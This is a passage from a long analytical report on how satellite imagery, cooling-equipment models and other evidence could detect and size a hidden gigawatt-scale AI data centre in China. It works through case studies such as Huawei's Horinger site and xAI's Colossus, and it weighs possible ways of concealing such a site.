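A person can't inspect every large building in China, so a wide search would need software to make the first selection. Koopmanschap and Barten's evidence that this can work is *Data Center Classifier*, a program that AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four below 10 MW, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

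Cooling equipment plausibly explains this pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten note that large cooling towers and water-cooled chiller plants are economical only above about 5 to 10 MW. Smaller data centres use the same air-cooled units as hospitals and supermarkets. A gigawatt site is a hundred times larger than the size at which the classifier began to fail.

How much confidence the perfect score deserves depends on the number of large sites that Clymer tested, which Koopmanschap and Barten's summary of his results omits. If a program finds all *n* sites in a random sample, the lowest true detection rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is

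$$0.05^{1/n}$$

This is 74% for 10 sites, 90% for 30 and 97% for 100. The summary also doesn't give a false-positive rate (the share of other buildings the program wrongly labels as data centres) or describe the images he trained it on. If most of them showed American sites, for example, the program could do worse on Chinese sites with several storeys and indoor substations.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10 MW figure rests on this one analysis. They conclude that satellites can reliably detect larger sites, whereas FAS calls automated detection "primarily conceptual" and thinks many data-centre buildings may be too generic to identify. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because recognising a data centre in a picture of one is much easier than finding it among all the buildings in a country. Clymer's result, as reported, does not show how many false alarms a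 countrywide search would produce.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to relying on detecting secret data centres. They worry about sites with around 5,000 chips each that together carry out one large training run. A single campus with 460,000 Ascend chips is far easier to find in satellite images than the same chips split among many small buildings.

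### Why most alarms would be false

The number of false alarms depends on the base rate, which is the share of true targets among everything searched. China has around 500,000 industrial companies above the size at which the government collects regular statistics. Suppose that one in five has a large building, which makes 100,000 buildings to check, and that exactly one of them is a hidden gigawatt site. Suppose also that a classifier recognises the site with 99% probability and wrongly flags 1% of the other buildings. The chance that a flagged building is the hidden site is then

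$$\frac{0.99 \times 1}{0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times 99{,}999} \approx 0.1\%$$

The program has been right 99% of the time, and 999 out of every 1,000 alarms are still false.

A second sign makes a big difference if it is independent of the first. Assume that 5% of the falsely flagged buildings also have a large new power line, and that an observer would spot the line at the true site 90% of the time. A third sign, such as rows of generators, could have the same rates:

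| Signs required | False alarms left | Chance that the true site is still on the list | Chance that a listed building is the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 1,000 | 99% | 0.1% |
| Classifier and power line | 50 | 89% | 1.8% |
| Classifier, power line and generators | 2.5 | 80% | 24% |

These rates are all invented, but they illustrate a real trade-off. Each extra requirement shortens the list but raises the chance of throwing out the real site, to 20% by the last row.

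It is difficult to find a second sign that is independent of the first. A semiconductor factory can trigger a false alarm because it has lots of cooling, and it is likely to have generators and a big power line too. If 30% of 1,000 false alarms shared the second sign instead of 5%, 300 would be left instead of 50. Signs from a different kind of source are therefore better, such as a land sale to a company with no known business, which has little to do with how a roof looks.

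The classifier would also correctly flag publicly known data centres. A research institute linked to the Chinese government put the number of AI data centres built or announced in China at more than 250, according to Strider and SCSP (2025), an intelligence company and an American think tank. An observer could remove the documented ones from the list of flagged sites, but in a place like Ulanqab that might be a mistake, because the hidden site could be documented under a false description.

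The search is still practical. At 20 minutes each, one analyst could check 1,000 flagged buildings in about two months, and setting a minimum size would remove most of them, because few have room for a gigawatt of equipment. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) did a similar search worldwide, mapping commercial solar farms and onshore wind turbines from satellite images and using a second model to remove the first model's false positives. That task was easier in one respect, because solar farms and turbines are numerous and look much the same everywhere.

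By the same arithmetic, the search would end with two or three suspicious buildings even if China had no hidden site. Someone would therefore have to investigate each building before calling it a discovery.

### Shifted coordinates and blank tiles

Chinese maps also introduce location errors. China requires published maps to use a coordinate system called GCJ-02, which shifts every point by up to several hundred metres. The distance and direction vary from place to place. Baidu, which runs one of the country's main map services, applies a further shift. Satellite images from foreign providers normally use the same unshifted coordinates as GPS.

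An observer who copies a location from a Chinese map into Google Earth may therefore end up at the wrong building. VNET's planned 73 hectares would make a square about 850 metres wide, so a 500-metre error is enough to put the location on a neighbour's campus. In a cluster, the neighbour's building may well be a data centre too, and the observer could mistake it for confirmation. Free software can reverse the shift to within a few metres, but the result is still worth checking against a road junction or river bend that appears in both the map and the image.

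Some Chinese map services blur sensitive places or leave them blank, but this doesn't affect Sentinel-2 images or images bought from abroad. Google Earth's sharp images of remote counties can be several years old, so an empty field in a 2023 image is no evidence against a campus where construction began in 2024.

Blank map tiles can help a search. In August 2020, BuzzFeed News published an investigation by Megha Rajagopalan, Alison Killing and Christo Buschek into the detention of Muslims in Xinjiang. Killing had noticed that Baidu's satellite map showed plain grey squares over the sites of known detention camps. The team looked for other grey squares and checked those locations in uncensored images from foreign satellites.

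About five million tiles across China were blank, covering military bases, power stations, mines and some ordinary factories as well as prisons. The team cut the list to roughly 50,000 locations in Xinjiang by focusing on places near towns and main roads, because a camp needs supplies and staff. They identified 428 sites with the features of prisons or camps, such as thick perimeter walls and guard towers, and used interviews with former detainees and other records to support the findings. The project took about two years.

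A similar search for data centres would be harder. Fewer than 1% of the locations on the shortened list turned out to be detention sites, and a single AI campus would be far rarer. Baidu might also leave an AI campus uncensored if officials wanted it to pass for an ordinary business. If a blank tile did cover a large building with heavy cooling, it would still be worth getting a satellite image of the site.

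### The missile silos of 2021

Analysts found China's new missile silos much faster. In June 2021, Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California, revealed a field of about 120 silos under construction in the desert near Yumen, in Gansu. They used commercial images, including Planet's. Builders had put dome-shaped shelters over many of the holes, but China had already used the same kind at a known missile training area in Inner Mongolia. The silos were also about 3 km apart in a regular grid, a layout that would not fit a mine or wind farm.

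Less than four weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field near Hami, in eastern Xinjiang. Other researchers reported a third, in Inner Mongolia, in August. Work at Yumen had begun around March 2020, so that field went unreported for about 15 months, compared with less than five for Hami. US Strategic Command responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along about China's nuclear forces, which suggests that the American government already knew.

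Outsiders found the silo fields while they were still being built in remote desert, in two of the regions where a hidden data centre might be. But each field spread an unusual pattern over hundreds of square kilometres, whereas a gigawatt campus could fit into one or two and could look like any other industrial site until its cooling equipment arrived. Once analysts knew the silo field design from Yumen, they needed only weeks to find it again at Hami. Similarly, the first hidden AI campus would probably take much longer to find than a second one built to the same plan.

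## Estimating its power and telling whether it is running

The cooling equipment is the best guide to how much power an AI data centre can use and whether it is running. It has to be big enough to remove the heat from every chip in the building, it usually stands outdoors, and its fans turn when the site is running.

### From fans to megawatts

FAS notes that SemiAnalysis sells a data-centre model based partly on satellite images, but only to clients. Epoch AI publishes its method, which has four steps:

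1. Identify the type of cooling equipment.
2. Estimate how much heat one unit can remove, from the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. Epoch fitted these relationships to the specifications of hundreds of products, with separate models for air-cooled chillers and cooling towers.
3. Multiply by the number of units, then divide by a "cooling overhead" to get IT power.
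4. Multiply IT power by the peak PUE to get total facility power.

As a formula, the third step is

$$\text{IT power} = \frac{\text{capacity per cooling unit} \times \text{number of units}}{\text{cooling overhead}}$$

The overhead, a number between 1 and the peak PUE, allows for the heat that the equipment removes from power supplies and lights.

Suppose an observer finds 500 air-cooled chillers on a plot in Inner Mongolia. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), the Tennessee site had 121 chillers in September 2025, enough to support about 200 MW, or 1.65 MW each. With a cooling overhead of 1.2 and a peak PUE of 1.4, the Chinese site would have

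$$\frac{500 \times 1.65\ \text{MW}}{1.2} \approx 690\ \text{MW of IT power}$$

and about 960 MW in total.

Given Epoch's usual error of a factor of 1.4, there is an 80% chance that the site's total power is between about 690 MW and 1.35 GW. The observer could be confident that the site was far bigger than Horinger, but couldn't tell whether it had passed a gigawatt.

A chiller's real capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating conditions its owner chooses. Counting more chillers doesn't reduce this error much, because the estimates for identical chillers would all be off in the same direction.

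In practice, Epoch hasn't seen errors that large. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were almost exact. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with other reference values, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the predictions were 77% to 118% of those values. These results are weaker evidence of accuracy than they appear, because the errors were larger at first and Epoch then tuned the model partly on the same reference values. Most of the sites in its database are in the US, so the error could be larger for Chinese equipment.

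Other evidence narrows the range more than a better count of fans would. When Epoch knows the number of chips, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other IT equipment. It trusts this method more than the cooling model. For OpenAI's site at Abilene, Epoch has six estimates of total power, based on chips, cooling and direct reports. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. An observer of a secret Chinese site is unlikely to have even two such estimates.

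### Seven towers in Omaha

A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, is the best-documented check of the cooling model. The model puts the capacity of its seven two-fan cooling towers at 210.5 MW. A permit states that the towers can handle 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's standard conversion, three gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies

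$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396\ \text{W} \approx 212\ \text{MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%.

Thirty-three such towers could remove a gigawatt of heat, but a site with 33 towers may use less power than that. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that each building there has just 79 MW of IT power, so its seven towers could remove 2.7 times as much heat as its computers produce. Spare towers and a margin for hot, humid days might explain part of that gap. At the same ratio of cooling capacity to IT power, a Chinese site with 33 towers would have only about 370 MW of IT power, and one with the 769 MW typical of a gigawatt site would need 68 towers.

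Although the model was right about the cooling towers, they were a poor guide to IT power. For a site with cooling towers, I would trust an estimate of IT power much less than the Omaha match suggests, unless other evidence supports it.

### The wrong type of fan at Fairwater

Misidentifying the equipment causes much larger errors than miscounting it. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water.

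From above, both kinds of unit are large fans in a row, but a fan moves much less heat when the air passing through it is dry. A 5.5-metre fan covers about 24 square metres. If it moves air at 10 metres a second and the air warms by 10°C, it removes

$$24\ \text{m}^2 \times 10\ \text{m/s} \times 1.2\ \text{kg/m}^3 \times 1{,}000\ \text{J/(kg·°C)} \times 10\,\text{°C} \approx 2.9\ \text{MW}$$

A fan of the same size on one of the Omaha towers accounts for 15 MW, about five times as much. A fivefold overestimate in Inner Mongolia could make a 200 MW site look like a gigawatt one.

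Two checks would catch most errors of this kind. The first is whether the building has room for that much equipment, which is how Epoch noticed the problem at Fairwater. The second is whether images from cold days show a plume of water droplets, which cooling towers often produce and dry equipment never does.

The model doesn't cover designs like Amazon's, which have no obvious outdoor fans. At Envision's Galaxy campus, an observer would first have to identify the outdoor equipment, probably from photographs taken on the ground.

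### Watching Horinger start up

Huawei's data centre at Horinger is the best public example of this work in China. Epoch AI followed it from bare land to 170 MW of IT power:

| Date | What Epoch AI found | IT power in operation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October 2023 | Builders begin clearing all three zones after an official ceremony | 0 |
| 24 February 2025 | Building 1 structurally complete; Building 4 still lacks several cooling towers; shells of Buildings 2 and 5 under construction | 0 |
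| 11 June 2025 | Building 1 finished, with fans turning | 42 MW |
| 5 March 2026 | Vapour above some of Building 1's towers; no vapour at Building 4 and a crane still over it | 42 MW |
| 12 May 2026 | Building 4 finished, with fans turning and cars parked in front | 87 MW |
| 18 August 2026 | Building 5 finished, with fans turning | 170 MW |

Moving fans are the strongest of these signs. Many satellites record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart and combine them into one picture. Anything that moves in between appears in a slightly different place in each colour, so a turning fan has coloured smudges. Epoch saw these smudges on only some of the fans at each building, which is normal for equipment with spare capacity.

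Vapour is good evidence that a building is running, but its absence usually means little, because warm or dry air makes it invisible. In the March image, however, vapour was visible at Building 1, so the weather allowed it to form, and its absence at Building 4 was more informative than usual. Epoch concluded from this and the crane that Building 4 wasn't yet running at full capacity.

Parked cars are the weakest sign that a data centre is running. FAS points out that they show only that staff are probably on site, and builders and guards also drive to work. At Building 4, they were useful mainly because the building was complete and its fans were turning.

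None of these signs shows how hard the computers are working. Engineers run the fans while testing a new building, and FAS notes that an observer can't determine fan speed from an image. Epoch AI therefore ranks the world's largest data centres by the power they can draw, not the power they use.

Sometimes Epoch has to estimate a start date without seeing any activity. It judged the first Omaha building to be operating because the roof had been complete for six months and the surrounding equipment had looked finished for five months. At Horinger, Building 2 was structurally complete by June 2026, and the local government announced that its completion paperwork had gone through around 23 September. Epoch added three months for installing servers and expects the building to be operating on 22 December, though this date is less certain than its precision suggests.

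### Why press reports give Horinger 286 MW

Xataka, reporting on Epoch's analysis, says Horinger has four buildings with dense cooling and a capacity of 286 MW, and that three of them are operating. On its own page, Epoch puts the three at 170 MW and expects a total of 216 MW once Building 2 is also operating.

Empty racks probably explain the difference. Epoch multiplies each building's capacity by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the surrounding district, the Horinger New Area. Applied to the press figure, that gives

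$$286\ \text{MW} \times 0.76 \approx 217\ \text{MW}$$

which is almost exactly Epoch's figure for the same four buildings. The 286 MW is therefore probably what they could support with every rack full.

Xataka also reports about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. These chips correspond to the 170 MW in the three operating buildings, which works out to 1.5 kW per chip. Dividing the 286 MW by the same number of chips would wrongly give 2.5 kW.

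The electrical equipment gives a rough check on the power estimate. According to Xataka, Epoch compared its estimate with a substation capacity of 304 MW and backup generators totalling 230 MW. At a peak PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, 216 MW of IT power needs 259 to 302 MW in total, which the substation could just supply. If every rack were filled with equipment running at full power, the site would need 343 to 400 MW, more than the substation's capacity. Either the owner doesn't intend to run the site that way, or it will need a larger connection. The generators could support only 164 to 192 MW of IT power, but it isn't unusual for a large AI site to have backup for only part of its load.

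The 76% is an average for a whole district, so any one building could be nearly full or half empty. For a hidden site, an observer would have no such figure. It would be safer to report what the cooling can support and give the number of working chips as a separate, much less certain estimate.

### Checking announcements in Ajman and Memphis

Khazna's opening date for the Ajman site was as unreliable as its claim about the steel structures. In October 2024, Khazna said the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, although FAS says most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. Builders were still working on the roof in November 2025. By then Khazna had moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which FAS considers much more realistic.

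FAS used the size of a substation to estimate the power supply of Colossus, xAI's first large data centre, in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published an annotated satellite image showing an existing 8 MW substation and the site of a future 150 MW substation. FAS saw a third substation about as big as the second and inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility supported this inference by stating that xAI had requested another 150 MW and that a new substation was under construction. The method worked because there was a labelled substation nearby for comparison, which an observer in China would rarely have.

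Even a correct reading of the substations would have underestimated the site's power, because they suggest a grid supply of about 300 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, which implies a total of 408 to 476 MW at the usual peak PUE. Gas turbines on the site could supply the difference. Epoch's cooling estimates for the site, as FAS reports them, ranged from about 200 to 500 MW, which included the correct figure but was too wide a range to be of much use.

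The turbines also show that images can correct official records. According to FAS, xAI was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 in April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra ones, and FAS counted 12 in a satellite image from that October. The April photographs came from a chartered aeroplane, which nobody could fly over a secret site in China, but a sharp satellite image would also have been enough to count the turbines.

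### The gigawatt claim at Colossus 2

The clearest dispute over a gigawatt site concerned Colossus 2, also in Memphis. In January 2026, Musk said it was operating as the world's first gigawatt training cluster and would reach 1.5 GW in April. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* (2026) reports Epoch's reply that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling. That was too little to run the advertised 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips at full power, even in winter.

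SpaceX, which now owns the site through SpaceXAI, later gave figures in a stock-market filing that make the size of the gap clear. The first group of about 110,000 chips used approximately 210 MW, or 1.9 kW each. Epoch takes this to be the power of the servers alone. With its 14% allowance for other IT equipment, 550,000 chips would need

$$550{,}000 \times 1.9\ \text{kW} \times 1.14 \approx 1{,}190\ \text{MW}$$

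The cooling could handle 350 MW, less than a third of that. No plausible error in the cooling model would close the gap, because even an error of a factor of two, which Epoch treats as the extreme, would raise the estimate only to 700 MW.

Epoch now estimates that the site had 239 MW of IT power in January, 490 MW in April and 946 MW by mid-June. At the usual peak PUE, the June figure implies total power of between 1,135 and 1,324 MW. The site therefore passed a gigawatt of total power between April and June, close to the May date Epoch had predicted in January. The filing describes at least 440,000 chips, so the site probably reached a gigawatt with fewer chips than Musk had advertised.

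The cooling equipment visible in the images shows what a site can support now, but gives little indication of when the next delivery will arrive. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that Colossus 2 would pass a gigawatt in February, which was at least two months too early.

The June estimate is unusually well supported. It is based on the chip groups in the filing, which add up to at least 830 MW of server power. Epoch separately calculated that the cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and that the turbines could supply about 900 MW. The early chiller counts are also close. *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) counted 119 chillers in August 2025, two fewer than Epoch found in September.

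Epoch's latest estimate for Colossus 2 is still 946 MW of IT power. The site's users are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the software company Cursor. Epoch expects a third building to raise its IT power to 1,531 MW in February 2027, ten months after the date Musk gave for 1.5 GW. Epoch expects only about 1,390 MW of cooling by then, so the site would also need mobile coolers to reach 1,531 MW.

### What thermal images add

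A thermal satellite measures the infrared radiation that surfaces give off, which depends mainly on their temperature. In principle, it can show that a finished building has started operating even if the fans are hard to see.

The detail visible in a thermal image depends on its pixel size. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises images with 3.5-metre pixels. At that size, a 12-metre-long air-cooled chiller is three or four pixels long and less than one wide, so a row of chillers would appear as a warm stripe. The free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have pixels of about 100 metres, so VNET's planned campus at Ulanqab would be eight or nine pixels across. The whole campus would fit inside a single one-kilometre pixel from MODIS, a NASA instrument.

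When a site starts up, its chillers, cooling plant and transformers get warmer. A 250 MVA transformer that loses half a percent of its power as heat gives off more than a megawatt, day and night. The chips produce far more. A gigawatt spread over VNET's 73 hectares is

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{W}}{730{,}000\ \text{m}^2} \approx 1{,}370\ \text{W/m}^2$$

which is more than the midday sun delivers. But nearly all of it leaves in moving air or water vapour, and the satellite mostly sees the surfaces that the air has passed. A cooling tower can look surprisingly cool, because evaporation removes the heat without making the tower very hot. Temperature is therefore a poor measure of megawatts.

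Sunshine causes the most confusion, because the surfaces it heats can be mistaken for a source of waste heat. *The data heat island effect* used MODIS data to show that the land around data centres warmed by an average of 2°C when they began operating, and implied that waste heat was responsible. Masley, a blogger who writes about AI's environmental effects, responded that buildings and paving can be 20 to 35°C warmer than grass on a sunny day. He argues that if a tenth of a pixel changes from grass to roofs and car parks that are 20°C warmer, the pixel's average temperature rises by 2°C even if every computer is switched off.

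He also estimates how much the waste heat could warm the surrounding land. For a 100 MW data centre, he assumes that 2 to 5% of the heat reaches the ground within 1.6 km, and calculates a warming of 0.02 to 0.05°C. Scaling this up to a gigawatt gives 0.2 to 0.5°C, still much less than the effect of the building itself.

One of the paper's results doesn't fit Masley's explanation, and he admits he can't fully account for it. The temperature jumped when the data centres were listed as operational, rather than rising gradually during construction. The listed dates may instead mark the end of building work. Until somebody checks them, coarse thermal data can't show whether a particular site is running.

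Sharp images taken at night avoid much of the problem. Roofs cool quickly after sunset, but concrete and asphalt stay warm for hours, so the best time is just before dawn. The observer should also compare the site with similar buildings in the same image. Horinger would be a good place to test this, because its North Zone has the same weather as the two AI zones but less cooling capacity.

SatVu goes further, claiming it can detect a data centre starting up days or weeks before any public announcement and monitor it around the clock in any weather. Early detection is plausible, but constant all-weather monitoring is not, because thick cloud blocks thermal infrared and a satellite sees a given place only when it passes overhead. SatVu was also advertising to investors. Its first satellite had failed in December 2023, and according to FAS, its second, HotSat-2, launched on 30 March 2026, more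 than two months after the article appeared. The article gives no error rate and doesn't list any start dates that SatVu identified correctly.

FAS leaves thermal images to future research. Epoch already uses thermal video from drones to tell when some sites are operating, but a foreign observer couldn't fly a drone over a guarded site in China. On a clear night, a thermal satellite image with 3.5-metre pixels would probably be enough to tell a running gigawatt site from an empty one. It would not show whether the site was running at 600 MW or 900 MW.

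### What images cannot tell

In late 2024, the AI policy researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power, because they show little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. Epoch's later results have weakened the claim about power consumption, at least for the power a site *can* use. Images of a finished building still show little about the number or type of chips inside.

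The type of chip matters most in estimating a site's computing capacity, and it adds much more uncertainty than the power does because nothing outside the building shows which chips are inside. Epoch AI estimates that VNET's 221 MW at Ulanqab supports 123,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the chips are Ascend 910Cs. The same power would support about 42,000 if they were H20s, as at Alibaba's Zhangbei site, and 260,000 if they were the Nvidia chips used at Colossus 2.

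Ownership is also invisible in satellite images, and a site's users can change without any building work. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to use the entire computing capacity of Colossus 1. The chips kept the same owner and cooling, so a satellite image from June would not have revealed the deal.

Telling whether the data centre is training models or serving users is harder still. Demand from users rises and falls over the day, whereas a long training run keeps its chips busy day and night, so frequent thermal images might in theory show a difference. But the outside temperature also changes how hard the cooling works, and an operator can fill quiet hours with other jobs.

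## Ways of hiding the site, and how far a clean search can be trusted

A builder who expected satellites and analysts to look for the site could pick a location or cover story that removes some of the evidence the search methods above rely on. Well-informed people disagree about how much that would help. In October 2024, Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a gigawatt would be easy to hide in China because the country builds so many factories that outsiders wouldn't notice one more large user of electricity. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that giant data centres are hard to hide because they are the size of small cities and use as much electricity as entire power plants produce.

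Patel is probably right that a gigawatt would not stand out in electricity totals. His argument is weaker for cooling equipment, because a data centre has far more of it outdoors than most factories that use as much power. He also thought China could build such a data centre in about six months. But VNET took 16 months to open its first 38 MW at Ulanqab, and a longer build gives satellites more chances to detect the construction.

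Each form of concealment removes different evidence:

| Form of concealment | What it removes from view | What remains | Best evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known cluster, another owner's name | The link between the building and its real user | The whole building | Accounts, chip deliveries, staff |
| Converted smelter | Land clearing and new power lines | New outdoor cooling, missing metal | Sharp images, metal trade |
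| Military compound | Visitors and most public records | Cooling and power equipment | Satellite images |
| Underground site | The data halls | Excavated rock, entrances, power supply, a way out for the heat | Images taken during construction |
| Underwater site | The data halls and outdoor fans | Ships, cables, a station on shore | Ship tracking, images of the coast |
| Several smaller sites | Any single gigawatt building | The same number of chips, and more staff | Insiders, chip tracing |

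### Another owner's name

The easiest way to hide the site is to give a false or incomplete account of who uses a building in a known cluster, because nothing physical has to change. An observer would find the site, see an ordinary company's name on the permits, and have no reason to look further.

Financial records are one way to catch this. VNET, for example, is listed in New York and regularly reports how many megawatts its customers use. If satellite images showed hundreds of megawatts of cooling in operation while the landlord reported little income from it, somebody else would probably be paying. A private or state-owned landlord wouldn't have to publish such figures.

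Military ties are too common among the organisations building China's AI data centres to single out a secret site. Strider's *China's AI Infrastructure Surge* counts 856 such organisations and finds documented ties to the army or the defence industry at 88 of them, about one in ten. However, Strider sells this kind of research, and a loose definition of "ties" would raise the count.

Intercepting the site's internet traffic would not help much either, because the heaviest traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten add that an operator could disconnect the training network from the outside.

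### A converted smelter

Patel's example is an aluminium smelter that stops making metal and starts training AI. He doubted that outsiders could detect the switch, since China could open other smelters to replace the lost output. He said the largest Chinese smelter uses more than 5 GW. That is several times the 1.4 GW that Yunnan Shenhuo draws at full output, so he may have been thinking of a group of plants, but his argument applies equally to a smaller smelter.

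Converting a smelter into a data centre would defeat two of the best ways to find a new site, because the power lines already exist and nobody has to clear any land. But a smelter releases much of its waste heat through roof vents in its long sheds, and computers can't run at the temperatures inside. The new owner would need to add hundreds of chillers or dozens of large cooling towers to a plant that previously had little cooling equipment for the amount of power it used. The new equipment would be visible in a sharp satellite image.

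Deliveries to the plant would change too. A smelter uses about two tonnes of alumina, a white powder refined from ore, to make each tonne of aluminium. A plant making 650,000 tonnes of aluminium a year therefore needs about 3,600 tonnes of alumina a day, or about 60 railway wagons. If these deliveries stopped while the plant kept drawing a gigawatt, aluminium traders would have reason to ask why. Replacement smelters would keep national output steady, but this plant's output would still fall, and the new smelters would themselves be conspicuous.

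Koopmanschap and Barten treat electricity records and satellite images as independent checks, so a site that looks ordinary in one may stand out in the other. A data centre hidden at a smelter supports this view, because its power use would look normal but its cooling would not. However, an observer would have to examine known smelters to notice the cooling, and a search for unexplained buildings would skip them.

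### A military compound

Building the data centre on an army base would keep out journalists, inspectors and neighbours, and would let the owner avoid most public paperwork, but satellites could photograph it as easily as any other place. The chillers, generators and substation would look the same as at a commercial site unless the army covered them, and chillers are hard to cover because they need a lot of open air.

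The Chinese military's routine purchases of AI equipment can become public. Taipei Times (2025), carrying a Reuters report, says that Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation analysed several hundred tenders that the army's procurement network had issued over six months. Reuters couldn't verify all of these tenders, but its own review of procurement notices and patents found that organisations affiliated with the military wanted and used Huawei chips. An order for half a million chips, however, would be very unlikely to go through the same website.

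A hidden site would still need electrical equipment from a supplier. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* predicts that foreign customers will wait longer for Chinese generators and transformers, and that the delays will be a sign that China is diverting them to its own data centres. Such delays would be a poor way to detect one site, because a gigawatt takes as few as five large transformers and worldwide demand has already lengthened waiting times.

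### Does Beijing Military City contain an AI campus?

A construction site about 30 km south-west of Beijing appears to be the only specific location anyone has publicly proposed for a secret Chinese AGI data centre. The Financial Times reported on the site in January 2025, and some experts call it Beijing Military City. According to Taiwan News, it covers 1,500 acres (6 square kilometres) and work probably began in mid-2024. Global Construction Review's *China building 'doomsday fortress' 10 times bigger than Pentagon* reports more than 100 cranes there.

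Joe Webster, in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, suggests that the complex could conceal an AI campus. Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, gives several reasons:

- The complex is huge and has room to expand.
- Its military purpose would explain the heavy security and give China a way to deny the project.
- The signs of underground construction suggest that parts of the complex will be out of satellites' view.
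- Nearby Qinglong Lake could cool the computers and partly mask their heat.
- One big campus avoids the delays of training a model at several distant sites.

He also says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, based on what he calls a preliminary, non-specialist review. He adds that the Communist Party would try to conceal any evidence of a covert programme. That is true, but it means the lack of evidence can't count in favour of his hypothesis.

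The military complex is big enough, at about eight times the area of VNET's planned campus, but Webster's comparison with Meta's data centre in Richland Parish, Louisiana, exaggerates its size. His figure of 92 acres for Meta's campus matches the 4 million square feet of floor space that Meta announced, but the land covers 2,250 acres, more than the whole complex.

The lake is the weakest part of the case. It would have to release the heat from its surface, and a lake typically loses about 40 watts per square metre for each degree that it is warmer than usual. If the lake covered two square kilometres, a gigawatt would warm it by

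$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{W}}{2 \times 10^{6}\ \text{m}^2 \times 40\ \text{W/(m}^2\text{·°C)}} \approx 12.5\,\text{°C}$$

A lake that much warmer than its neighbours would stand out in free thermal images, and in a Beijing winter it would stay unfrozen while the others iced over. To avoid drawing attention to the site this way, the operator would have to release most of the heat into the air, through the same chillers or cooling towers as at any other data centre.

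The power supply is a less decisive test. A gigawatt is only about 3 or 4% of Beijing's peak demand, so the city's grid could probably provide it. The site would need at least three 220 kV lines or two 500 kV lines, but in a large city these may run through tunnels, so an observer should look for a very large substation and for trenches leading to it.

Al Jazeera (2026) compared Planet images taken between January and April 2026, which showed roofs going onto several central buildings and noticeably fewer cranes by 1 April. The article describes concrete structures, roofing and machinery, but no cooling equipment. This is only weak evidence against Webster's hypothesis, because builders normally install cooling after the roofs. If the finished complex has no more cooling than an office district, the hypothesis will be very hard to defend.

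A command bunker would be a simpler explanation for what outsiders have seen. A former American intelligence official quoted by Construction Briefing (2025) expects a secure command centre to replace the Cold War one in Beijing's Western Hills. Dennis Wilder, who once led the CIA's analysis of China, told the Financial Times that the deep holes and tunnels would hold bunkers for China's leaders. This explanation is also partly inference, and Renny Babiarz, a former analyst at the US agency that studies satellite images, cautioned that a full assessment of the underground work would need more data.

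The command centre's security, excavation and size would look the same with or without a gigawatt of AI chips beneath it, so they hardly raise the probability that the chips are there. Even Webster thinks the complex is probably also a command centre. That makes it an odd place for China's scarcest chips, because foreign intelligence agencies already watch it and it would be among the first targets in a nuclear war.

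Several hundred chillers would show that a site is a gigawatt-scale data centre, but a few would not, because a command centre also needs computers and air conditioning.

### An underground site

Tunnels can hide the data halls, and China has long experience of digging them. Project 816 is a nuclear plant inside a mountain beside the Wu River, near Chongqing. Work began in 1967, and about 60,000 soldiers and labourers eventually took part. They removed some 1.5 million cubic metres of rock to create 104,000 square metres of floor space. The government cancelled the project in 1984, before the plant had produced anything, and declassified it only in 2002.

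A gigawatt site would need a similar amount of room. Huawei's 384-chip system fills 16 racks, so 460,000 chips would take about 19,000 racks, or 57,500 square metres at three square metres per rack, including aisles. Rooms for power and cooling could double or triple that, to between 115,000 and 170,000 square metres. Modern builders would be much faster than those at Project 816, as China's dams show, with more than 200 km of tunnels at Baihetan alone.

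The excavated rock would be hard to miss. If the site required digging out two million cubic metres, the broken rock would fill about three million cubic metres, because loose pieces leave gaps between them. Piled ten metres high, it would cover 30 hectares. Removing it over two years in 20-cubic-metre trucks would take about 200 loads a day. An observer might mistake the work for a mine, a railway tunnel or a dam, but could later check whether one appeared.

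Heat is a bigger problem for an underground site than space. The surrounding rock can't absorb it for long. Warming rock by 10°C stores about 22 million joules per cubic metre, so a year of output from a gigawatt site would warm

$$\frac{3.15 \times 10^{16}\ \text{J}}{2.2 \times 10^{7}\ \text{J/m}^3} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{9}\ \text{m}^3$$

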